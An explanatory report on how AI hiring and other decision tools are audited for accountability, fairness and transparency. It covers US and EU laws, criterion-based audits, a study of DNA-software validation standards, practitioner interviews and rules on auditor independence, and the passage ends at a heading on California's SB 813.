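# Testing AI Systems for Accountability, Fairness and Transparency

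## What the three principles ask for and what counts as a test

Lawmakers, companies and professional bodies commonly set accountability, fairness and transparency as principles for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a public benefit. An AI audit assesses such a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations so that someone has to answer for the result. An auditor cannot work out what to measure from the principles alone. Two people can agree that hiring software should be fair and still disagree about a particular program, because one counts how many women it recommends and the other checks whether it would treat the same CV differently under a man's name. Each principle therefore needs a definition specific enough to test.

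Suppose an employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read and buys a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool reads each applicant's CV and questionnaire answers, then marks the applicant "recommend" or "reject". A recruiter interviews people from the recommended list and seldom opens the rejected files. Many real employers use similar tools, and several governments now regulate them.

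### The three principles

Accountability is a relation between people or organisations, and only loosely a property of software. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable when a "forum", whoever judges the agent, can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215. Clause 61 had the English barons elect twenty-five of their own to guard the charter. Four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, and the whole body could enforce the charter by arms.

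Kun applies the same scheme to AI as a chain of steps. Someone delegates a task to a system. The forum asks for an explanation, receives a response, debates it, reaches a judgment and imposes a sanction, and the system then changes. Kun includes this last step because accountability is meant to improve future conduct, and punishment is only a means to that end. Kun nevertheless holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Scholars disagree about what the sanction must cover, and Kun notes that Lindberg (2013) counted only penalties for failing to answer the forum's questions.

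Kun sometimes treats the AI system itself as the agent. For an audit, the agent has to be a person or an organisation, because a screening tool cannot appear before a tribunal or pay a fine. Identifying who that is can be difficult, since the vendor can blame the employer's settings for a bad rejection and the employer can blame the vendor's model. A governance test checks who is responsible for a system and whether their controls work. In the invented case, it would check which named person has the authority to reverse the decision when the tool wrongly rejects someone, and whether that person has ever done so.

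In an audit, fairness means the absence of unjustified disadvantage to a group or a person. This definition is close to anti-discrimination law. The California Civil Rights Department's *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement* (2024) quotes a White House document that describes algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" disfavouring people because of race, sex and similar characteristics. Treatment differs if changing only the applicant's name would change the tool's answer. Impacts differ if the tool recommends, say, 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, which can happen even if sex is not an input. "Unjustified" leaves room for a defence, mainly where impacts are unequal. For example, a tool that screens for a nursing licence will favour whichever group holds more licences, but if the job legally requires one, the employer can cite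 that requirement.

A discrimination test of the screening tool would check whether it recommends a substantially smaller share of one group than of another. A tool that rejected half of all applicants at random would do well on this narrow test, given enough applicants, even though it would be a poor way to hire. The definition also excludes the question of whether software should judge applicants at all.

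Transparency means that the people who need information about a system get it in a form they can use. How much information is enough depends on who they are. For a hiring tool, Colorado's new law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires different information for the employer and the applicant. The vendor must give the employer a statement of intended uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations and instructions for use. The employer must give a rejected applicant, within thirty days, a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. Publishing the tool's source code would not help either of them much. A disclosure test checks whether required information exists, whether its intended readers can find and use it, and whether it is complete and true. In this case, a tester might check whether a rejected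 applicant can learn from the employer's notice, without a lawyer's help, that a tool played a part in the rejection and how to get a person to review it.

The principles support one another, but meeting one is no evidence of meeting another. Accountability requires some transparency, because a forum cannot judge an employer it knows nothing about. The information need not be public, and Kun points out that disclosure can conflict with privacy, safety and intellectual property. An employer that publishes accurate figures showing that its tool disadvantages older applicants, and faces no consequences for them, is transparent but neither fair nor accountable.

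### What makes a test an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely, so a vendor's claim to have passed one is hard to check. In the stricter sense, an audit has a stated target (a specific version of a tool, used for specific jobs), stated expectations, and someone who must answer for the result. Several similar exercises lack at least one of these.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare systems. For example, the vendor might report how often its tool agrees with experienced recruiters on a thousand sample CVs. The score describes the tool's behaviour on those CVs, none of which come from this employer's applicants. An auditor could use the score as evidence, but only once someone had set a pass mark for this employer.

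In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down whom a system could harm, how badly, and what it will do about it. Its own staff usually do this, and usually before launch. An auditor can later check whether the organisation took the measures it promised.

A certificate is a declaration that a system or a management process met a standard on a given date. A reader who has only the certificate cannot tell which tests the assessor ran or whether the vendor has since replaced the model.

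Measurement is also only one part of auditing an AI system. Kun describes a 2024 study in which Ojewale and colleagues interviewed experts and reviewed 435 AI auditing tools. They sorted the tools into seven stages: discovering harms, identifying the norms to apply, gathering information through channels the developer provides, gathering it from outside, analysing performance, communicating the results, and pressing for change. Only the fifth is a test in the usual sense. An auditor needs the norms from the second stage to judge its results, and the system may not change if the auditor skips the last two stages.

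Auditors differ in their ties to the organisation they examine. An internal auditor works for it, for example on a vendor's quality team. A contracted auditor is a separate firm that the organisation pays. An outside auditor is independent of the organisation, such as a regulator, or a journalist or university group that submits test applications on its own initiative. Statutes do not always use "independent" this way. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company. The vendor may still commission the audit of its own tool, so an auditor who is independent under the city's law will often be a contracted one.

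These practices draw on financial auditing, social science and employment law. Financial auditors, who normally work with the cooperation of the company they examine, supplied the name and much of the procedure. The methods for detecting discrimination came from field tests, which social scientists have run since the 1950s and civil-rights groups adopted in housing and employment. Two testers who differed only in ethnicity would approach the same landlord, and researchers compared the answers across many such pairs. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used written applications instead of testers, answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Employment law supplied a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the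 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group rate, agencies will generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate whatever the employer's intent. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed extending the field-test tradition to algorithms, with designs that ranged from reading the code to sending in simulated users. In one of the best-known studies, published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

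### Which laws require such tests in December 2026

New York City's law is the only one below that already requires employers to have screening tools tested for discrimination. The others mostly require notices, records or risk assessments, or they forbid discrimination but leave employers to find out whether their tools discriminate.

| Law | What it means for a screening tool | Start |
|---|---|---|
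| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants | In effect 1 January 2023, enforced from 5 July 2023 |
| California, employment regulations | No compulsory test, but testing counts as evidence; records for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| California, privacy regulations | Risk assessment; notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools | Risk assessments 1 January 2026; automated decisions 1 January 2027 |
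| Illinois, Public Act 103-0804 | Ban on AI use with discriminatory effect; notice; no compulsory audit | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Yearly independent audits, but of large frontier-model developers, not of employers | Audits from 2028 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Documentation, notice, explanation and human review; no bias audit | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties, including a conformity assessment by the provider | 2 December 2027 |

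The New York audit must at least calculate selection rates (or scoring rates, for tools that give scores) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's rate divided by that of the most selected group. The employer is responsible even if the vendor arranged the audit. Local Law 144 requires the results to be published. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that the law requires no specific action on them, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

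California encourages testing less directly. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes the employment rules as clarifying how existing law applies to automated systems. Ward (2025) explains in *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* that the rules do not require anti-bias testing, but that such testing counts as evidence when someone brings a claim. An employer that never tested its tool may therefore have little evidence for its defence, which is presumably the "backdoor" mandate in the title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*.

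The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) sets out a separate timetable for the state's privacy rules. Businesses that must assess risks had to begin by 1 January 2026 and have until 1 April 2028 to send the agency an attestation and a summary. The duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 and apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgment. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who seldom opens the rejected files would probably not meet that standard, so the rules could cover the invented employer. However, the duty to offer an opt-out or an appeal has an exception for a tool that solely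 assesses ability to do the job and works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer would find it hard to rely on this exception without having tested both whether the tool works and whether it discriminates unlawfully.

Colorado's law has a lower threshold. It covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so a recommendation can suffice even if a person makes the final choice. The law also retreats from the state's 2024 AI act, which would have required annual impact assessments. Lawmakers scrapped that act before its start date of 30 June 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* recounts. The replacement applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a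 lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it. The interim draft rules kept the date in October. The US Chamber of Commerce objected, and Crenshaw (2026), writing on its behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

Illinois has two laws that are easy to confuse. Public Act 103-0804 amended the state's Human Rights Act and concerns employers. The AI Safety Measures Act of 2026 concerns companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Its compulsory audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

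The European Union's duties on hiring systems start on 2 December 2027, not on 2 August 2026 as many older papers state. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start for the stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III of the AI Act, a list that includes AI used in employment. The recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, which set out the detailed expectations, and the late creation of national bodies for assessing conformity. The AI Act's general transparency duties were not postponed and have mostly applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

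Even in December 2027, the EU duty will not require an outside auditor for most hiring tools, because the AI Act lets their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The high-risk rules will cover tools already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Tools intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys a screening tool in 2026 could therefore keep using it outside those rules as long as its design does not change significantly.

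## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be failed

Turning one of the three principles into a test that an employer can fail takes five steps. The auditor starts with the principle and then makes a true-or-false claim about the particular system. Next, the auditor turns the claim into a criterion, which is a requirement with a definite scope, such as certain jobs over a certain period. The auditor then identifies the evidence, meaning the records or measurements that will show whether the employer met the criterion. Finally, the auditor sets a pass condition, which states in advance what the evidence has to show and what the auditor will report if some of it is missing.

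The table applies the steps to the invented employer's screening tool. The 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule and the thirty days from Colorado's law. The other numbers are illustrations.

| Principle | Accountability | Fairness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone at the employer can reverse the tool's wrong rejections, and does | The tool does not recommend one sex at a substantially lower rate than the other | A rejected applicant can learn that the tool played a part and how to get a human review |
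| Criterion | The employer shall name a person with authority to overturn rejections, who shall decide every review request within 14 days | For sales jobs over the past 12 months, the lower selection rate shall be at least 0.8 of the higher | Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer shall send a notice stating both facts in plain language |
| Evidence | The written appointment; 40 review requests picked at random; 5 dummy applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected and who ask for a review | The tool's answer for every applicant, with self-reported sex | Notices to 50 rejected applicants picked at random; 20 test readers |
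| Pass condition | The appointment predates the requests; all 40 decisions were on time; the reviewer reverses all 5 dummy rejections | The ratio is 0.8 or higher; if sex is unknown for more than 10% of applicants, the auditor reports no conclusion | All 50 notices were on time and state both facts; at least 18 readers can repeat both |

The dummy applicants are needed because a log with no reversals could mean either that the tool made no mistakes or that the reviewer approves whatever it does. The test readers check that the notice is understandable, since it could contain both facts and still be unclear. The fairness test is the simplest to apply. If the tool recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio is 0.6 and the employer fails.

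A useful check on any draft criterion is to describe the evidence that would make the employer fail it. If nobody can, the wording needs more work.

### Choosing what to test

A criterion must also specify what it applies to. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), written for the European Data Protection Board, distinguishes the model, the system and the process. In the invented case, the model is the trained algorithm that scores an applicant's text. The system is the whole product, which adds the software that extracts text from CVs, the cut-off score and the screen that recruiters see. The process runs from when an application arrives to the final decision, so it includes the recruiters.

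An auditor can test a model cheaply on sample applications but will miss faults outside the model. For example, the CV reader might drop the work history from CVs with an unusual layout, or the employer might have raised the cut-off score, and neither would change the model's results in the test.

Testing the whole product would catch both faults, but it wouldn't show what recruiters do with the output. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that spreads candidates over several pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. Two groups could then have equal recommendation rates but unequal chances of an interview.

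An audit of the whole decision process would find that gap. However, it costs more, its results hold only for that employer, and it does not show which part caused the problem. It can also miss a fault in the tool. If recruiters favour women on the recommended list, men and women may get interviews at equal rates while the tool still rejects qualified women.

A 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues, cited in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), found that about 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% the full system. Davis, Martin and Moon reviewed 58 documents on audits meant to cover more than the model, but some still covered only the model. For example, one 2025 audit of "systems" for classifying melanoma reported only model metrics, such as the share of melanomas detected.

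Aircraft certifiers avoid this mismatch by testing at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. The fairness criterion in the table concerns the product's recommendations, so by that rule a vendor's test of its model alone could not satisfy it, and the accountability criterion needs evidence about people.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm BABL AI, have used criteria of this kind commercially since 2022. Their "criterion audit" borrows from financial auditing. An independent auditor decides whether a system complies with a law or standard by checking it against published criteria, and the system must meet all of them. Each criterion must be something the auditor can verify or observe, and must be clear enough to support an unambiguous opinion.

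In the kind of audit Lam and colleagues describe, the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the tests, much as a financial auditor checks accounts that the company's staff prepared. The auditor first learns how the tool works from a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation or by reading message logs. The published report states whether the tool met each criterion and gives the overall result. Lam and colleagues argue that this arrangement spares auditors from judging their own tests, but they concede that direct testing by the auditor may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

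For New York City's law on hiring tools they wrote fourteen criteria in three parts:

- **Disparate impact analysis** has eight criteria on how the company compared the tool's results between groups. The company must justify its choice of data and of the outcome that counts as being selected. It must also list the settings that users can change, identify those that affect outcomes, and disclose which ones it used in the analysis. Without that list, a vendor could publish figures for a lower cut-off score than the employer uses. An impact ratio below 0.8 is not an automatic failure, but the company must explain why the tool disadvantages the group.
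- **Governance** has three. Some person or committee must answer for the risk of disparate impact, have defined duties and influence over changes to the product, and have carried out those duties before the audit began.
- **Risk assessment** also has three. Within the past year, the company must have identified how bias could arise and evaluated those risks from the viewpoint of several affected groups.

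The city's law explicitly requires only the first part. Lam and colleagues added the others because they doubt that a company can analyse disparate impact rigorously without them. A company that has never noticed the effect of page order, for instance, is unlikely to measure it.

Some of the fourteen criteria do not meet Lam and colleagues' own definition. Any auditor can establish whether a risk assessment is less than a year old, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether it was "sufficiently rigorous", as the criteria also require. Lam and colleagues leave such questions to trained judgment, while acknowledging that little training exists. They also disclose that their firm would benefit commercially if audits became more common.

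### How "consider" and "address" let weak tests pass

Forensic laboratories show in detail what happens when a requirement is loosely worded. DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people. An analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number into probabilistic genotyping software. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. A US laboratory must validate the software by testing it on samples of known origin before using it in criminal cases.

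The American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, sets requirements for validating these systems. It is still in use, and the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists it as fully implemented since May 2025. In 2023, a federal court in Pennsylvania counted one program's compliance with the standard as a reason to admit its results.

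Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard with five public validation reports from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They extracted every sentence containing "shall", chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was ambiguous, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports could pass as compliant. The researchers then inferred the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found shortfalls at each of five stages:

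- **Scope.** The aim was to test the software together with its user. In their main tests, Palm Beach and Maryland entered the true number of contributors, which an analyst on a real case does not know. New York's 2021 report shows why that flatters the results: its analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.
- **Expectations.** Laboratories were supposed to test against specifications set beforehand, but the reports often gave none. Maryland found false-negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".
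- **Measurement.** To see how much results vary between repeated runs, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples in 2021. Neither explained why its number was enough.
- **Judgment.** The tests were meant to establish which kinds of sample the software should not handle. No report used the errors it found to set such a limit.
- **Reporting.** Outsiders should have been able to check the work, but the reports often described the test samples only as "varying" in composition.

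According to the standard's foreword, "shall" marks a provision as mandatory and open to audit, but a laboratory only has to do what the verb after "shall" requires. Laboratories "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and a laboratory can address precision without measuring it. Palm Beach did not measure the precision of the version it was validating, suggesting that its validation of an older version and its other tests were sufficient. Laboratories shall also "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A laboratory can do that by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down, without counting wrong answers.

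Other gaps came from what the standard left out. Test samples must represent the range of cases that the laboratory intends to analyse, but the laboratory does not have to write that range down, so nobody can check whether the samples represent it. The standard also sets many requirements for "studies" without specifying who must conduct those studies. A memo in Colorado's report suggests that the software's developer did at least part of the work.

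The study shows what the standard's wording permits, but it doesn't show that the standard made laboratories careless. Three of the reports predate ASB 018, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance with it. A stricter assessor might have failed some of them. The study also covers only five reports, while the developer counts 91 US laboratories using this software, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such programs. These limits don't weaken the finding about the wording, because a laboratory needs only one permissive reading to claim compliance.

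According to the AAFS Standards Board's record of comments on the draft, one reviewer warned that laboratories could run studies that met the standard but were "wholly inadequate". The board replied that it could not act on the comment because it gave no specifics. Another reviewer asked for a requirement to test with one and two contributors too many. The board marked this "accept" and added language on over- and underestimation. In a second round, it also agreed to change "should" to "shall" in that section. This made the published sentence mandatory, but it still required laboratories only to "consider" over- and underestimation.

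A version that a laboratory could fail might read:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall record how many mixtures it will test and why that is enough, what it will count as a false positive and a false negative, and the highest rate of each that it will accept. Its analysts shall estimate the number of contributors to each mixture without knowing the true number. The laboratory shall run the software with that estimate, with one more contributor and with one fewer, and report both error rates for each. If either rate exceeds its limit for a given number of contributors when the analysts' estimates are used, the laboratory shall not use the software on casework mixtures estimated to have that number.

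This is much longer than the original, mostly because it says who does the work, what they write down beforehand and what happens after a bad result.

### Flexible wording or fixed minimum tests

The drafters had reasons for not being more specific. When reviewers asked for a minimum number of samples, the AAFS Standards Board replied that the right number depends on the DNA test, the laboratory's settings and the samples it handles. A laboratory might need only a few four-person mixtures to decide not to interpret such mixtures, while one that plans to interpret them needs many. SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, draft guidance from a working group of forensic scientists, makes a similar case. Only some programs need calibration to the individual laboratory, so a study that is essential for one program may be pointless for another.

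The same holds for hiring tools. A rule that every audit must cover 1,000 applicants would be easy for a supermarket chain to meet and impossible for a firm that hires ten people a year. Fixed tests also become outdated, and vendors can tune a product to pass them. Lam and colleagues warn that overly restrictive legal requirements turn an audit into a checklist, but that overly broad ones change nothing.

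Unlike flexible wording, fixed minimums let outsiders compare one organisation with another and stop an organisation from defining the requirement so that a difficult test no longer applies.

The board's argument is a good one against a universal sample size, but it does not justify letting a laboratory withhold its reasoning. The reviewer who asked for a minimum had also offered an alternative, a rule on how a laboratory must determine that its sample is large enough, but the board settled for "sufficient studies". Jin and colleagues recommend specifying who is responsible, the minimum they must do and the intermediate steps that other requirements depend on. A standard can specify all of these and still leave the sample size to the laboratory, as the rewritten requirement does.

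That compromise works less well for the pass mark. A laboratory that chooses its own acceptable error rate could set it at 20% in advance, measure 16% and pass. The people harmed by a wrong answer, such as defendants or rejected applicants, have no say in that rate. Where errors mainly harm people outside the tested organisation, there is a strong case for having someone else set the limit, as US agencies did for selection rates with the four-fifths rule.

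## Who chooses the tests and who carries them out

Even when a law sets the pass mark, someone has to decide which groups to compare and which measure to use. Two competent teams can decide differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the invented employer, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
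| White women | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Teams can reach different verdicts on the same tool without miscalculating or hiding anything. One team compares the selection rates of men and women (50% and 46%, a ratio of 0.92) and of white and Black applicants (50% and 40%, a ratio of 0.8). With a threshold of 0.8, the tool passes both comparisons. Another team compares all four combinations of race and sex, finds a ratio of 0.6 for Black women and fails the tool. A team with a threshold of 0.9 would fail it on race alone. A team that compared errors instead of selection rates might disagree with all of them, since measures of fairness can conflict.

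New York City's law limits this choice by requiring figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Often no such rule applies. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts have no clear guidelines for choosing a fairness measure and often follow a legal requirement or their organisation's habits. They commonly pick one measure and use it for every protected characteristic.

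### What practitioners do

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees, held in June and July 2024. The interviewees worked on four AI projects, covering sign language translation, equipment modelling for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition. The researchers started with the company's testers, since testers normally check software, but soon learned that data scientists, programmers and designers were also checking for bias, so they widened the sample. The final sample included nine data scientists and only four testers.

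Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing, so the people who built a model were largely the ones who judged it. They mostly improvised their methods. They tried a model, adjusted it and tried it again, or altered images and generated artificial examples to represent people missing from the data. They also calculated standard measures such as accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Teams can't use accuracy to judge fairness unless they calculate it for each group. A face-recognition system that is always right for 90% of people and wrong half the time for the other 10% is 95% accurate overall.

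The interviewees described several obstacles:

- **Unclear measures.** One said the team did not always have clear metrics, which made bias hard to identify. Another said that bad metrics had made a model look better than it was.
- **Poor data.** Teams had too few examples of under-represented groups to test how well a model worked for them.
- **Lack of time.** Pressure for quick results kept some teams from investigating bias in depth.
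- **Few usable tools.** Free fairness-testing tools exist, but many are hard to learn, poorly documented and seldom maintained. The company's teams rarely used them.
- **Lack of knowledge.** Many people had never tested AI before, and some teams lacked anyone with the experience to recognise certain biases.

This evidence comes from one company, and none of the four projects studied was a hiring tool. The researchers recruited volunteers, then colleagues the volunteers recommended. They give examples of each obstacle but don't count how many people mentioned it, so the study can't show which matters most.

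In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed a wider group of 26 practitioners, whose projects spanned 23 countries. These practitioners also complained about unclear definitions, weak support for measurement and tight deadlines. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Teams often put model performance, delivery dates and unfinished features ahead of fairness. The spread of countries makes it less likely that the first study's findings reflect only one company's habits, although Ronnie de Souza Santos worked on both studies.

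According to Boufaied and colleagues, a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, which surveyed 267 practitioners, found that researchers concentrated on correcting algorithms, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and with auditing with little knowledge of users' demographics.

### How much to leave to the team

The argument for letting practitioners choose the tests is that they know how people will use the system. One interviewee in South America described changing the shirts, positions and hands of people in images to reduce bias, presumably for the sign-language translator. A general list of protected characteristics would not have included hands. The invented employer's staff might know that many applicants have foreign qualifications, which the tool's CV reader handles badly. Because no single measure of fairness suits every use, Boufaied and colleagues favour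 definitions that fit the context and that developers, lawyers and others agree on early in a project.

The argument against this freedom is that it lets teams choose whatever is easiest to calculate or looks best. The interviews support the concern about ease, since teams short of time and data fell back on familiar measures, but they contain little evidence that teams deliberately pick flattering results. Teams still have an incentive to do so. A team launching next week with all four selection rates calculated could report only the ratio by sex, 0.92, without falsifying anything. A reader of that report could not tell whether the team had left out the figure for Black women or never calculated it.

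Writing down the reasons for each choice before seeing any results makes it harder to choose tests that produce a preferred result. The employer's team might record that it will compare all applicants from the past 12 months by sex, race and combinations of the two, using a threshold of 0.8, and explain why. It could add comparisons later as long as the report labels them as additions. The record should also list any results the team has already seen, such as figures from the vendor's trial run, because the team could otherwise write the plan to fit them.

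Someone outside the team should approve both the plan and the final report. That person can work for the same company but needs the authority to reject either one and should have no stake in the launch date. A compliance officer whose bonus depends on the launch would be a poor choice.

A fixed minimum set of tests deals with omissions more directly. If every audit had to include New York's three comparisons, the employer's team could add one for foreign qualifications but could not drop the one for Black women. But a hurried team may run only the required tests.

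The interview studies did not test whether these safeguards work. None of the safeguards would help a team that has too little data on a group to calculate a meaningful rate.

### What affected people choose

The people a system rates may care about different things from the people who test it. Luo and colleagues asked 18 members of the public, none with AI training, to define fairness for a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. The model used a public German dataset with 20 facts about each of 1,000 people. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first said what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight existing fairness measures, and participants used an interactive tool to turn their ideas into criteria that could be calculated, with thresholds they set themselves.

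They produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on how the model uses information | 18 | The developers must leave out gender, foreign-worker status and telephone ownership |
| Existing measure of results | 15 | Unskilled workers with good credit are as likely as others with good credit to get a good rating |
| Combination of existing measures | 8 | Changing a person's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate |
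| New measure of results | 6 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers and others are equally likely to get a good rating |

Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure concerned a legally protected characteristic. The other 13 concerned things such as a person's type of job. Most participants wanted more than one criterion, and most of their thresholds allowed results to deviate from the ideal by no more than 20%. Two participants rejected a single threshold and set different ones for different situations.

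An auditor could not simply adopt all of these, because a model that does not use gender can still produce unequal results, and nobody can check for them if the organisation never collects gender. One participant partly anticipated this problem, objecting to collecting such data but allowing that someone might want it for statistics.

The study was small and covered only credit. None of the 18 participants had been refused by this model; 12 had been approved for a loan before, and five had no experience of loans. The researchers presented existing measures only as examples, but explaining them may have influenced what the participants built.

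The answers would still be useful to the employer's team. Rejected applicants might object to a tool that penalises career breaks, for instance, and the team could add a comparison of applicants with and without career breaks to its plan. But if 18 people propose 47 criteria, someone still has to decide which ones count, and should explain that decision too.

### What makes an auditor independent

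Hiring an outside firm helps only if the firm can afford to lose a client over bad results. The client pays the auditor's fee and can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. Banning fees that depend on the result stops the client from paying for a pass, but the auditor still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again.

Another option is for someone else to pay the evaluators. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the AI company Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding. The proposal covers the most advanced general-purpose models, including Anthropic's own, but fees create the same problem for hiring tools.

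Independence also depends on who may see the report. If only the client receives it, the client can ignore a bad result or keep it secret. New York City requires employers to publish a summary. Illinois's law on frontier models, as the committee describes the bill, gives the state's attorney general and its emergency-management agency access to the full report and requires the developer to publish a summary. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk. It would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential but could otherwise criticise the developer freely.

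Some relationships make a fair judgment unlikely, whatever the auditor is paid. An auditor who helped build a tool would be judging their own work, and one who hopes for a job with the vendor has a reason to be lenient.

### California's laws on AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Assembly Bill 1405 regulates AI auditors, while Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate some of them as experts in assessing risk. Neither law requires a company to have its AI audited.

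#### Assembly Bill 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must submit information including any certifications it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. Registration requires no examination or minimum experience, but the auditor must assign people who together have the necessary skills. The public registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement.

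The law bars several conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not audit a client if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the client.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
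- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can now start negotiating for a job with the client the day after the audit ends.

The auditor must give the client a report with the results, the evidence behind them, suggested remedies where appropriate, and the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. The law does not require anyone to publish the report. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years and may not retaliate against employees who report violations. The agency can refer a case to the attorney general, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the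 problem. Licensed accountants must also register, but they satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. They can satisfy the reporting rules the same way if the report covers the required subject matter.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to the invented employer. An audit of whether its review procedure meets a state requirement seems to be covered. A statistician who only calculates impact ratios is measuring the tool's results, which may not count as assessing "internal controls, processes, or systems". The agency can adopt regulations that might settle the point.

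#### Senate Bill 813

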